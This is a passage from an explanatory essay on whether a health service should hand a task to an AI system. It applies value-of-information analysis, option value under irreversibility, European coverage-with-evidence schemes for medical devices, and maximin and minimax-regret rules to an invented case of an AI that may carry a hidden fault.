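Suppose that the service runs the AI in the background on 1,000 of its own cases while staff go on making the decisions, and that experts then count the serious errors the AI would have made. A sound AI would make 0.2 on average and a faulty one 4. Starting from a 10% chance of a fault, a count of zero lowers it to about 0.25%, a count of one lowers it to about 5%, and a count of two raises it to about 50%. The break-even point is 34%, so the service should delegate after a count of zero or one and otherwise keep the task with people. A sound AI passes this test 98% of the time and a faulty one 9% of the time. The expected net benefit of running the study and following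 its result is:

117 × 0.982 − 25 × 0.091 ≈ 113 QALYs a year

That is about 21 more than the 92 from delegating immediately, so this modest study would be worth more than four fifths of the EVPI. A study of 100 cases would be worth about 6 QALYs a year, and one of 5,000 cases would be worth almost the full 25.

Most studies have too many possible results to work through by hand. *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do the calculation by computer simulation. The program draws one possible truth, simulates the data the study would produce if that were the truth, updates the estimates, picks the option that now looks best, and records the net benefit that option would have under that truth. It repeats this many times, averages the recorded net benefits, and subtracts the expected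 net benefit of the best choice without the study.

The study also has to be worth its cost. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* defines the expected net benefit of sampling as the EVSI minus both the cost of the study and any health patients forgo while waiting for approval. In the invented case, 1,000 cases are only four days' work, but getting permission and having experts judge the errors could take months. If people keep the task in the meantime, a delay of a little over two months cancels the first year's gain. If the decision will stand for five years, studying first is better even with a six-month delay, yielding an expected 507 QALYs against 460 for delegating at once. The service might also delegate during the study if it could undo the delegation.

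### Why statistical significance should not decide

Many regulators and hospital boards would instead ask whether the AI's advantage in such a study was statistically significant, meaning that data this favourable would rarely turn up by chance if there were no real difference. Claxton's *The Irrelevance of Inference* (1999) is the classic attack on this habit in health economics. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* gives the core of the argument, which is that the choice cannot be put off, because carrying on as before is also a choice. A wrong choice does the same harm whichever option is current practice, so a rule that allows change only after a significant result favours current practice without justification.

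*Bayesian Approaches to the Value of Information* (Claxton, 1999), a companion paper on drug regulation, called the usual standards arbitrary. Researchers are supposed to choose the smallest difference worth detecting and calculate the trial's size from it, but they can instead pick a size they can afford and work back to the difference. A significance test also gives the probability of the data if a hypothesis were true, but the person deciding needs the probability of the hypothesis given the data. The same standard applies whether a thousand or a million patients are waiting. Claxton proposed that a regulator should accept a claim once further research would cost more than its expected benefit.

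The paper illustrates this with four hypothetical technologies, each with the same expected cost and benefit. With a quality-adjusted life year valued at $50,000, good existing evidence and 1,000 patients a year, the best trial has 609 participants. If each participant costs $1,000 more, no trial is worth running, although the expected value of perfect information is still $9.8 million. With poorer existing evidence and 5,000 patients a year, the best trial has 2,129 participants. Applying a single standard of proof would lead to the wrong decision in most of these cases.

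Vickers and colleagues apply the argument to prediction models, using an invented model that helps decide which men need a prostate biopsy. Tested on 600 men, it would avoid a net nine biopsies per 100 patients at the usual 10% risk threshold, an advantage that is not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.058). At a 5% threshold, even 250,000 patients would probably not be enough to establish significance. *Smaller clinical trials for decision making* similarly reports that as researchers cut the sample from a real trial, significance became less likely, but the conclusion about adopting the treatment hardly changed.

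The argument is right about the choice itself, but Vickers and colleagues still want good statistical evidence that a model works before including it in the comparison, because a model built on random noise can produce a favourable decision curve. The argument also assumes that changing practice has no substantial costs that can't be recovered, which may not hold for a service that has let its trained staff go.

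Another weakness appears if the AI makes no serious errors in the background study of 1,000 cases. By the usual statistical standard, its true rate could still be as high as 30 per 10,000, six times the staff's rate. On the invented model, however, the probability of a fault drops to 0.25%, so the service should delegate with some confidence. Nearly all of that confidence comes from assuming that the AI's error rate must be either 2 or 40 per 10,000. Claxton accepted that such assumptions strongly affect the result and thought that regulators should police them.

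### Two answers about the same heart-attack model

Some of the most carefully worked examples concern risk prediction models, which are formulas for estimating a patient's chance of some event. In *Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They built it from the records of 17,796 non-US patients in a large drug trial, and asked whether American hospitals should use it to decide who gets more aggressive treatment. The trial also had 23,034 American patients, but the researchers began with only 500 of them to imitate an ordinary validation study.

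The researchers set the treatment threshold at a 2% risk of death, which makes one true positive worth 49 false positives. Net benefit was 0.0692 with the model and 0.0672 with treating everyone. The difference of 0.0020 was far from significant (confidence interval −0.0050 to 0.0055), but the model was still the best choice on the evidence. To estimate the value of resolving the remaining uncertainty, the researchers resampled the 500 patients 10,000 times. Treating everyone came out ahead in 24% of the resamples. Choosing the best strategy in each resample gave an average net benefit of 0.0699, compared with 0.0694 for always using the model, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) was 0.0005 per treatment decision. Across the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year, that equals 400 true positives gained or 19,600 false positives avoided.

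Two years later, Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues calculated that a validation study of 1,000 more patients would have an EVSI of 0.00101, or 806 true positives a year. This is twice the earlier EVPI. Within one analysis, no sample can be worth more than perfect information, but the two papers set up the problem differently. Both started from 500 American patients, but the 2025 paper replaced the resampling with probability distributions for the death rate and the model's accuracy. Each distribution began from a flat prior, which treats every value between 0 and 100% as equally likely before the data come in. This gave an EVPI of 0.00125, of which the 1,000-patient study would capture about four fifths. Increasing the sample beyond 4,000 patients would add little.

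Using flat priors multiplied the EVPI by two and a half, though few readers would notice such a technical decision. For the deaths, a flat prior works like adding two imaginary patients, one whom the model catches and one whom it misses, so 2 misses in 43 real deaths become 3 in 45. Because a missed death counts so heavily at this threshold, the flat priors cut the model's expected lead over treating everyone from 0.0020 to about 0.0002. That makes the choice almost a tie, and information is worth most when the options are close. Anyone who uses such a figure to set a research budget should see it calculated under more than one reasonable prior.

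### What exists for AI

There appears to be no published full value-of-information analysis of an AI system that acts without a person's approval. The nearest is probably *Artificial Intelligence for Caries Detection* (Schwendicke, Cejudo Grano de Oro and colleagues, 2022), a German study of software that finds tooth decay on X-rays. Its AI option is "dentists with AI", so a dentist stays involved. In a simulation of teeth over a lifetime, this option cost €378, compared with €419 for dentists alone, and kept the tooth for 62.8 years instead of 60.4.

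The EVPI was €12.40 per simulated case. Knowing whether the patients had a high or low risk of decay was worth €6.61, while training the AI on more data was worth only €0.87. Knowing what the AI would cost was worth nothing, because no price in the assumed range of €4 to €12 per use would have changed the choice. These figures cover only money and put no value on keeping a tooth longer. Schwendicke and colleagues did not calculate an EVSI, so a health service could not tell from the study how large a trial to run.

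*A Systematic Review of the Methods and Quality of Economic Evaluations* covers 17 evaluations of AI-assisted cancer screening or diagnosis. Their main results suggested that the AI was worth its cost, but their sensitivity analyses were inconsistent. More value-of-information analyses could show which of the uncertain inputs are worth studying.

Wieman, Ramaekers and colleagues identified three common gaps in the evidence in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Assessment in Economic Evaluations of AI-Based Health Technologies*, presented at the 2025 European conference of ISPOR, the health economics society. Results from one setting may not carry over to another, clinicians may use the AI's output in unexpected ways, and the evidence soon goes out of date because the AI changes. Existing evaluations occasionally dealt with the first two gaps but never with the last. To account for differences between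 settings, they recommend pooling studies with a method that allows the true effect to vary by place. For AI that changes, they recommend repeated assessment. They also suggest value-of-information analysis for all three gaps. They give no worked example, so nobody has yet shown how well these recommendations work on a real product.

### Uncertainties that nobody put in the model

Like sensitivity analysis, value-of-information analysis covers only the uncertainties in the model. In the invented case, an analyst who left out the hidden fault would calculate an expected value of perfect information (EVPI) of zero and advise against any study. Analysts who rely on the method can therefore recommend the least research on the most poorly understood tasks.

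Sadatsafavi and colleagues ran into a mild form of this in 2023. In their sample of 500 patients, none of those below the 1% treatment threshold had died. With smaller samples, the calculation often found no uncertainty and returned an EVPI of zero, and the EVPI at first rose as they added patients. Test results could be falsely reassuring in the same way when an AI has not yet made a serious error. Flat priors are one remedy, with the drawback already described. The researchers say that both papers deal mainly with uncertainty from a small sample, and not with the chance that the sample came from the wrong population.

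The usual reply is that analysts can add the missing uncertainties by asking experts. In structured expert elicitation, analysts put the same carefully worded questions to several experts and turn the answers into probability distributions. Sadatsafavi and colleagues give a simple way to record an answer. If an expert's best estimate is 30%, and the expert is about as sure of it as if it came from ten patients, analysts record the answer as three patients with the condition and seven without. Elicitation is already in use for medical devices. Rothery and colleagues cite a 2012 study that asked about surgeons' learning curves in two shoulder operations.

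Experts may disagree about how the AI could fail. Model averaging handles this by weighting each account by its credibility. Suppose half the panel puts the probability of the fault at 2%, the other half puts it at 50%, and the service trusts both halves equally. The average is 26%, delegation is still slightly better with an expected gain of 31 QALYs a year, and the EVPI is 65 QALYs a year. Learning which half of the panel is right, but not whether this particular AI is faulty, would be worth 30 of those 65 QALYs. The analyst can also reserve some probability for a fault that nobody has named. In the original example, moving 2 percentage points of probability from the good state to an unknown fault that would lose 1,500 QALYs a year raises the EVPI from 25 to 55.

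The reply works fairly well for problems that people suspect but have not measured, such as an AI that may not suit a new hospital's scanners. It works less well for problems that nobody has imagined, because the 2% and the 1,500 are then guesses with no track record. The service also cannot treat the calculated EVPI as a safe minimum, because adding a danger can lower the EVPI by turning a close decision into a clear one. Calculating the EVSI also requires judging what a study would show if the fault existed. In the scanner case, more testing at the original two hospitals would have had no value.

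Even so, a rough estimate may be enough to decide whether a study deserves a closer look. Suppose a study costs £250,000, or 10 QALYs, and the decision will stand for a year. The EVPI in the original example is above 10 QALYs for any fault probability between 4% and 92%. If no expert would give an estimate outside that range, the panel can work out what the study could detect without settling on an exact probability.

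## Holding back when a decision cannot be undone

Whether a health service should delegate a task while it studies the AI, or study the AI first, depends on how easily it could take the task back. If it delegates now and lets its staff go, it may be unable to return the task to people if the AI turns out to be faulty, whereas keeping its staff leaves it free to delegate next year. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known, called option value, can justify keeping a task with people for now even though delegation looks better on average.

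The argument applies whenever a decision is hard to reverse, its results are uncertain, and the service could learn something useful before committing. It doesn't depend on disliking risk or on thinking that machine errors are worse than human errors.

### Where the idea comes from

Economists first developed this idea for decisions about land use. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

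Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning in two periods. A planner who leaves land wild in the first period can still develop it in the second, but a planner who develops it at once cannot change course. If the benefits of both uses become known before the second period, a simple comparison of averages undervalues leaving the land wild by:

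Option value = E[max(*B*₁, *B*₀)] − max(E[*B*₁], E[*B*₀])

Here *B*₁ and *B*₀ are the second-period benefits of developed and wild land. The formula has the same form as the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), but only a planner who has not yet built can use the information.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* applied similar reasoning to firms. Pindyck's earlier paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10%, building now has an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the firm should wait. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should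 build at once, because losing a year of sales would outweigh the benefit of seeing the new price first. The firm should also build the $800 factory now if it could not build later.

Health economists later took up the idea. In *Incorporating Option Values Into the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Technologies* (discussion paper 1999, journal article 2000), Palmer and Smith argued that health economics handled uncertainty less well than business did. The methods then available assumed that an investment was irreversible and that the information was fixed. In *The Option Value of Delay in Health Technology Assessment*, Eckermann and Willan (2008) compared three strategies: delaying adoption while a trial runs, adopting while the trial runs, and adopting without a trial. The best strategy depends on the cost of reversing the decision and on what patients lose through delay.

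### Ten years of the invented case

Suppose the delegation decision matters for ten years and that, whichever strategy the service chooses, it will find out after one year whether the AI has the hidden fault. To keep the calculation simple, the service leaves out the cost of the study and gives all ten years equal weight.

| Strategy | Calculation | Expected net benefit (QALYs over ten years) |
|---|---|---|
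| Delegate for good | 10 × 92 | 920 |
| Keep the task human for a year, then choose | 9 × 0.9 × 130 | 1,053 |
| Delegate now and take the task back if the fault appears | 92 + 1,053 − 0.1 × *R* | 1,145 − 0.1*R* |

*R* is the loss from reversal, in QALYs. The service incurs it only if the AI is faulty, which has a one-in-ten chance, so the expected loss is *R*/10.

Waiting beats delegating permanently by 133 QALYs. The service gives up the first year's expected gain of 92 QALYs but avoids a 10% chance of losing 250 QALYs a year for nine more years, an expected loss of 225. Fisher's formula gives 225 as the option value, which equals nine years of the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, would instead call the net figure of 133 the option value, but the decision is the same either way.

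If reversal costs little, delegating now is the best of the three options, because the service collects the first year's gain while it learns. Waiting becomes the best option once *R* exceeds 920 QALYs, or £23 million. That is nearly eight times the annual staff cost of £3 million, so the financial cost of reversal alone is unlikely to reach it. But reversal also takes time, and the faulty AI loses another 250 QALYs for each year the service spends rebuilding its workforce. Three years of rebuilding plus £4.3 million for recruitment and training would push *R* past the threshold.

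If the service could never take the task back, it would need to be much surer of the AI. It should then delegate at once only if the probability of the fault is below about 5%, compared with 34% in the simple calculation. The choice also depends on timing, because delegating permanently is better than waiting if the AI will be replaced within four years or if the study would take much more than two years.

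In an earlier paper, Eckermann and Willan showed that information about a technology already in use is worth less when reversal is expensive. In the invented case, the value of studying the AI after delegation falls from 225 QALYs to 225 − 0.1*R*. If *R* is above 2,250, the service would keep a faulty AI rather than remove it, so discovering the fault would be worth nothing.

### What makes delegation hard to undo

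Delegation can permanently harm a patient, use up money the service cannot get back, or destroy the service's ability to go back to having people do the work. These problems call for different responses.

**Harm to the individual case.** The calculation already counts permanent harm to patients as serious errors, and errors by staff are just as permanent. Such harm is a reason to wait only if the case can wait. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) makes this point about treatments. Nobody can reconsider the treatment of an acute illness later, but treatment of a chronic one can often wait until more is known. An AI that renews prescriptions can likewise hold an odd request for a doctor if the patient has three weeks of tablets left, but an AI that dispatches ambulances can't hold an emergency call. This kind of irreversibility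 is therefore mainly a reason to require a person's approval for particular actions, and only a weak reason not to delegate the task at all.

In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from Arrow and Fisher and from Dixit and Pindyck. Li argues that AI systems built to maximise expected value commit too early when nobody can undo the consequences, as with a $500 million trade placed by a single keystroke, and that people should lead on such tasks. The criticism is fair for a system that compares only the average outcomes expected today. However, option value is also an expected value, which software can calculate from a decision tree that includes waiting as a branch. Li has other reasons for keeping people in charge, such as the need for someone to answer for the outcome, but irreversibility alone doesn't show that a person would choose better.

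Software that a hospital has fitted to its own records has little resale value, so most of the investment is sunk. Standard accounting can hide this loss because, as Claxton and colleagues explain, assessors usually spread an up-front cost over all the patients the equipment is expected to serve. If approval ends early, the share assigned to later patients is lost. Suppose £2 of the AI's £5 cost per case pays for £2 million of installation work over ten years. Removing the AI after one year would waste £1.8 million, or 72 QALYs. That adds to *R* but is far below 920.

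Early investment can also tie a service to an outdated system. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait. A system installed today may absorb only a share of future AI progress without a costly rebuild. If the firm learns nothing from deployment itself, faster expected progress strengthens the case for waiting whenever the probability that later deployment will be profitable exceeds that share. For example, a firm that is 80% sure of deploying profitably next year, but whose present system could absorb only half of the improvement, has more reason to wait as expected progress speeds up.

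The model is about profits, and Tewari works for a venture capital firm. The model's conclusion also needs a qualification for high-stakes tasks. A modular system lets the hospital easily replace the underlying AI model, which reduces the risk of getting stuck with an old one, but frequent replacements also speed up evidence decay.

**Loss of the ability to return to human work.** Pindyck notes that investments in workers can be partly irreversible because hiring, training and firing are expensive. After delegation, experienced staff leave, training posts close, and those who remain may lose skill through lack of practice. This part of *R* probably grows over time, so a reversal that would be easy after a month may be very difficult after five years.

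It is also the part the service can do most about. Keeping a fifth of the staff available during the first year would cost £600,000, or 24 QALYs. Since the service needs them only if the AI is faulty, keeping them is worthwhile if it reduces *R* by more than 240 QALYs, or about one year of rebuilding. A service with a credible plan for returning to human work has a much better case for delegating early.

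### Seven questions before a verdict

Claxton and colleagues turned these considerations into a procedure for deciding whether a health service should fund a technology, with four possible verdicts. Applied to AI, approval would let the system do the task alone wherever the service needs it. "Approval with research" would allow the same while the service gathers more evidence. "Only in research" would let the AI act alone only on cases in a suitable study, and rejection would not let it act alone.

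The table adapts the seven questions to delegation and answers them for the invented case.

| Question about a technology | Question about delegation | Answer in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Is it likely to be cost-effective? | Is delegation better on average than the way staff do the task now? | Yes, by 92 QALYs a year |
| Would approval bring significant irrecoverable costs? | What would the service lose for good if it took the task back, and how long would that take? | *R*, which depends mostly on staffing |
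| Might more research be worthwhile? | Could new evidence change the decision? | Yes, the EVPI is 25 QALYs a year |
| Can the research take place with approval, or without it? | Can the service study the AI before delegating, and could it still do so afterwards? | Yes before, by running the AI in the background; harder afterwards |
| Will time resolve other uncertainties? | Is a price change or a better system on the way? | Left out of the example |
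| Is the research worth its cost? | Will the findings stay true for long enough to repay the study? | Probably, if they hold for several years |
| Do the benefits of approval exceed what it costs others? | Do patients gain more from delegation now than later patients lose by it? | Yes, if *R* is below 920 |

When delegation looks worthwhile and is easy to reverse, the service should delegate if no study is worth doing or if a worthwhile study can continue after delegation. In the second case, it should delegate and study at the same time.

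If delegation would prevent the study, the service has to weigh the gains to patients now against the value of the evidence to later patients. If the evidence is worth more, the right verdict is "only in research". Claxton and colleagues point out that a randomised trial may be impossible after approval, because of ethical objections, trouble recruiting patients, or a manufacturer with little reason to pay for it. Delegation adds another obstacle, because once staff stop doing the task, there are no current human results to compare with the AI's.

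High irrecoverable costs can change the decision even if the study could run just as well after approval. "Only in research" may then be the right decision for a technology that is expected to be cost-effective, because it avoids those costs until the results arrive. This happens in the invented case when *R* is above 920. This is the most important result for delegation, because a favourable average is necessary for approval but not sufficient, so a board can accept every number in the case for delegation and still reasonably hold back.

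It can be right to reject even a cost-effective technology if no study is worthwhile but something else will soon settle the matter. For example, a service that expects a much better AI next year might keep its workforce rather than dismantle it for this year's version.

If delegation looks worse than human work on average, approval is ruled out, but a study may still be worth running. If only general use can provide the evidence, Claxton and colleagues would allow approval with research, provided the evidence is worth more than the expected loss to patients while it is gathered. Irrecoverable costs make rejection more likely in this case.

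Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011) note in *Uncertainty, Evidence and Irrecoverable Costs* that if a technology's effects are uncertain enough, it can be right to reject it or allow it only in research, even at a price of zero. In the invented case, a free AI would raise the value of delegating permanently to 1,120 QALYs, but waiting a year would still be worth more, at 1,215.

The procedure doesn't always produce a clear verdict. Ciani, Epstein and colleagues (2018), in *Decision uncertainty and value of further research*, applied it to a stent-graft for complex aneurysms, which are bulges in the body's main artery. They found seven studies comparing the graft with open surgery, none of them randomised. The graft cost about £74,580 per QALY gained and had only a 9% chance of being cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY. Perfect information would have been worth £11.2 million over ten years,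 mostly because nobody knew which operation killed more patients. A short trial might have settled that. Ciani and colleagues still concluded only that conditional funding might be justified, depending on local priorities, which left open who should have access to the graft in the meantime.

### The case against waiting

If the AI is sound, today's patients are harmed by the delay, and most of them will not benefit from a better-informed decision later. Adding everyone's QALYs together, as the ten-year calculation does, treats this as an acceptable exchange, but a patient injured during the waiting year might disagree. *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* shows that properly accounting for time lowers the value of trials and increases the loss from delay, so fewer and smaller trials are worth running.

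Waiting is also useless unless someone learns more about the AI in the meantime. If the service kept humans on the task for a year without studying the AI, and then delegated permanently, it would expect 828 QALYs, 92 fewer than if it had delegated immediately.

A deeper objection is that some evidence comes only from use. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish independent learning, where information arrives without the irreversible step, from dependent learning, where only that step produces it. For example, an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. Dependent learning strengthens the case for going ahead, at least on a small scale. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the argument for holding back can disappear if only an irreversible commitment brings new information, and illustrates this with the release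 of genetically modified organisms.

Fisher and Hanemann thought that independent learning was the more common case in environmental decisions, because biologists can study a forest without felling it. With AI, independent learning seems possible for some questions but not others. A service can look for a hidden fault by running the system in the background on its own cases. But it can't find out this way how patients will behave once they know that no doctor is involved, or how quickly anyone will notice an error when nobody checks each case. Claxton and colleagues give another example, rare side effects, which may appear only in widespread use.

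Even if the service can learn only by using the AI, it may not need to delegate every case. Suppose it delegates a tenth of its cases for the first year, uses the freed staff time elsewhere, and learns just as much. It would expect about 9 QALYs in that year and 1,053 afterwards, or 1,062 in total. That is slightly better than waiting, and it beats full delegation once *R* exceeds about 830. Keeping the other nine tenths with staff should also make the pilot easy to reverse. In Tewari's model, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of what the firm learns exceeds the pilot's cost. However, a tenth of the cases may be too few to reveal rare errors, and a pilot on easy cases provides little information about hard ones.

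Option value can also get more attention than its size deserves. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified preserving more land but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. Similarly, in the invented case, waiting improves on delegating permanently by 133 QALYs over ten years, while the disputed decision to count the financial savings as health is worth 1,000.

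### What happened with medical devices in Europe

Several European countries have tried something close to these verdicts for medical devices. Under coverage with evidence development, a health system pays for a technology temporarily, on condition that someone collects more data. Federici, Reckers-Droog and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 decision-makers from 22 countries for *Coverage with evidence development schemes for medical devices in Europe*. Seven countries had such programmes for devices, with 78 schemes in the preceding five years.

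*Coverage with evidence development for medical devices in Europe* (Drummond, Federici and colleagues, 2022) compared the same programmes with the economists' recommendations. None had used value-of-information or real-options analysis, the formal names for calculations like the ten-year one. No country routinely compared a scheme with the alternatives of approving or rejecting the device. Whether a country restricted a device to a study or paid for it generally while collecting data depended mostly on the national programme and hardly at all on the device. For instance, Spain and Switzerland usually paid for all eligible patients, whereas England and Belgium usually paid only for those in a study.

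The schemes rarely ended in withdrawal. Federici and colleagues found information on final decisions for 24 of them, and in 22 the health system confirmed its coverage or extended the conditional period because of poor data. This may be because most of the devices worked. Some programmes, such as the French one for devices already on the reimbursement list, admitted only those that officials expected to be an improvement. But it may also be because health systems find it hard to stop funding a device once they have started. Drummond and colleagues could not determine whether the decisions were justified.

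Some evidence supports the less comfortable explanation. Officials in countries without device programmes rated withdrawal as the most serious of 13 possible challenges, at 4.5 out of 5. Those in countries with programmes rated it 3.0, the joint highest score in that group. Almost no schemes had clear rules for stopping early. In England, Claxton and colleagues reported in 2011 that threatening to withdraw approval merely because nobody had done the promised research was not considered ethical or credible.

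This matters for delegation because delegating now and reversing later assumes that the service will actually reverse. If reversal costs nothing, waiting a year is better when the service would reverse less than about 59% of the time after a fault appears. We can't estimate that percentage from the European record because nobody knows how many of the 22 devices deserved to lose their funding. But the record does give a reason to doubt a board that promises to take a task back without saying how.

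The Netherlands came closest to making such a promise credible. Before a scheme began, researchers, care providers, patient groups and manufacturers signed a covenant that set how effective the device had to be and how it would be withdrawn if it failed. For example, the Dutch conditionally funded renal denervation, a procedure that destroys nerves around the kidney arteries to lower blood pressure. The scheme ran from 2013 to 2016, the evidence fell short of the legal standard, and the procedure lost its funding in 2017.

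A covenant for delegation would have to specify the error rate at which the task returns to people, who will then do the work, and who will pay them. It would also need a rule for updates. Drummond and colleagues found only one example of a country planning for changes to a device during a scheme. In that French case, the maker of a new version of a heart monitor had to contribute data to the study of the old one. For an AI system that changes every month, planning for updates would have to be a normal part of the agreement.

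## Guarding against the worst case when probabilities are unknown

Such a covenant would limit the damage from a wrong decision, but the decision would still depend on the 10% chance of a hidden fault, which nobody has measured. Some economists and philosophers think that no one can justify a number like this for a new AI system, and that the care of 100,000 patients a year should not depend on it. Their rules need only a list of possible outcomes and how good or bad each would be. In the invented case, where the simple calculation favoured delegation by 92 QALYs a year, these rules mostly favour keeping the task with people or delegating only part of it.

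### The case against the 10%

Decision theorists use "risk" for choices where the chooser knows the probabilities and "ambiguity" for choices where the chooser does not. Drawing a ball from an urn known to hold 10 red balls and 90 black ones involves risk. If the chooser doesn't know how many of the 100 balls are red, the draw involves ambiguity. "Knightian uncertainty", named after the economist Frank Knight, and "deep uncertainty" mean roughly the same thing as ambiguity.

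Ronald Howard holds that a probability expresses what a person knows, so the health service can always supply one. The critics answer that this probability may still be unfit to act on. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein borrows Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could be made to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though hardly anyone would act on the answer. The article's opening section, *‘We simply do not know’*, takes its title from John Maynard Keynes and suggests that a probability may have no basis when, for example, the event is new or the parts of a system interact in ways that nobody can predict. Both seem likely for an AI agent in a hospital that has never used one.

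Assuming that the two states are equally likely does not help, because there is no more evidence for a 50% probability than there was for 10%. Under that assumption, delegation would lose 60 QALYs a year on average, so the task would stay with people.

More data may not help either. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which persist. Suppose an AI handles 10,000 patients in a trial. Researchers trace 9,500 of them, find two serious errors, and never learn what happened to the other 500. The true number of errors is between 2 and 502. A trial twice as large that lost the same share of patients would leave the error rate just as uncertain. Researchers usually assume that the missing patients resemble the rest, which gives an estimate of about 2.1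 errors, but they may be the ones the AI harmed. Manski calls precise conclusions drawn from unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude". Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, add that a Bayesian prior over the possible assumptions doesn't solve the problem, because researchers commonly have little credible basis for choosing one.

How often real tests of AI leave gaps this wide is an empirical question. The alternative rules cover only the dangers on the list, a limitation Manski acknowledges. Like an expected-value calculation, they miss any fault that nobody has imagined.

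### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. At worst, delegating the task loses 250 QALYs a year and keeping it with people loses none, so under this rule people keep the task.

Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. That shortfall, called regret, is the difference between what the service gets and what it would have got if it had known the truth:

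Regret(*d*, *s*) = max NB(*d*′, *s*) − NB(*d*, *s*)

Here *s* is the true state, *d* is the option chosen, and the maximum runs over all options *d*′. A service that kept its staff on the task misses out on 130 QALYs a year if the AI is sound, and one that delegated loses 250 a year if the AI is faulty.

| Option | Regret if the AI is sound | Regret if it is faulty | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
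| People alone | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| AI alone | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| AI on 34% of cases, people on the rest | 86 | 86 | 86 |

If the whole task must go either to people or to AI, minimax regret also keeps it with people. But the two rules can easily disagree. If a faulty AI lost only 100 QALYs a year, minimax regret would favour delegation. Maximin would still keep the task with people, even if the possible loss were one QALY and the possible gain a million.

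Maximin and minimax regret also differ in how they use evidence. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that in a large class of problems where the data cannot fully settle which option is better, it is optimal under maximin to keep the status quo whatever the data show. The background study of 1,000 cases leads to a similar result. If the service delegates after at most one error, a faulty AI would pass the test 9% of the time, for an average loss of 23 QALYs a year, so under maximin the service should never delegate, even after a perfect result. Under minimax regret the study is very useful, because the same test cuts the largest regret from 130 to 23 and nobody has to estimate how likely the fault is. *Learning Against Nature* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning from data of uncertain quality, favors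 minimax regret because maximin gives trivial results.

With the earlier figures, AI under human review gains 90 + 20*q* QALYs a year if the AI is sound and −290 + 400*q* if it is faulty, where *q* is the share of its serious errors that reviewers catch. Review is the best of the three undivided options under maximin when *q* is above about 73%, and under minimax regret when *q* is above 40%. The expected-value threshold was 69%. A board that distrusts the 10% figure and uses minimax regret may therefore have good reason to pay for reviewers who catch too few errors to be worthwhile on expected value.

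### Delegating a third of the cases

The last row of the table comes from an argument for diversification, as with investments. Let *f* be the fraction of cases the service delegates. If the AI is sound, the regret is 130 × (1 − *f*), and if it is faulty, the regret is 250 × *f*. One falls as *f* rises and the other grows, so the larger of them is smallest where they meet:

*f* = 130 / (130 + 250) ≈ 34%

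When a familiar option is worth *W* and a new one is worth between *L* and *U*, the general formula for the new option's share is (*U* − *W*)/(*U* − *L*) (Manski, 2009, *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*). *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the regret that remains after splitting as the product of the two possible losses divided by their sum, here 130 × 250/380, or about 86. Without splitting, the regret is the smaller of the two losses, 130.

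The fraction equals the break-even probability of the fault because minimax regret can be treated as a game against an opponent who picks the facts. In the invented case, the opponent would set the chance of a fault at 34%. At that probability, neither option is better on average and perfect information is worth the most, at 86 QALYs a year.

Manski gives the example of a disease that kills everyone who goes untreated. There are two treatments, one of which works, and nobody knows which. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either the whole population or nobody, while giving each treatment to half the people is certain to save half. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either approach.

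The argument for splitting is stronger when cases arrive over time, because the early ones serve as an experiment. In Manski's example of a school programme, the planner starts by giving it to 32.5% of pupils and recalculates the fraction each year as results come in, reaching 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%. Each year's split is the best one given what is known at the time, so the planner doesn't sacrifice one group to learn how to treat the next. A health service could do the same with an AI, provided it drew the delegated cases at random from its whole caseload instead of choosing the easy ones.

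An obvious objection is that two patients with the same needs would get different treatment by lot. Manski replies that they have the same chances beforehand, and that societies accept lotteries for jury service, tax audits and clinical trials, though in most matters they also insist that people actually receive equal treatment. Random assignment seems defensible while the service does not know which arrangement is safer, but much less so once it does. Splitting cases also protects patients only if a failure in one group does not affect the other. For example, an AI that writes false information into a shared patient record could harm people whose cases went to staff.

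Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when the evidence leaves enough uncertainty, infinitely many decision rules can satisfy minimax regret, and some of these rules lead to quite different policies on the same data. A board would then need another reason to choose one.

### When there is a range but no single number

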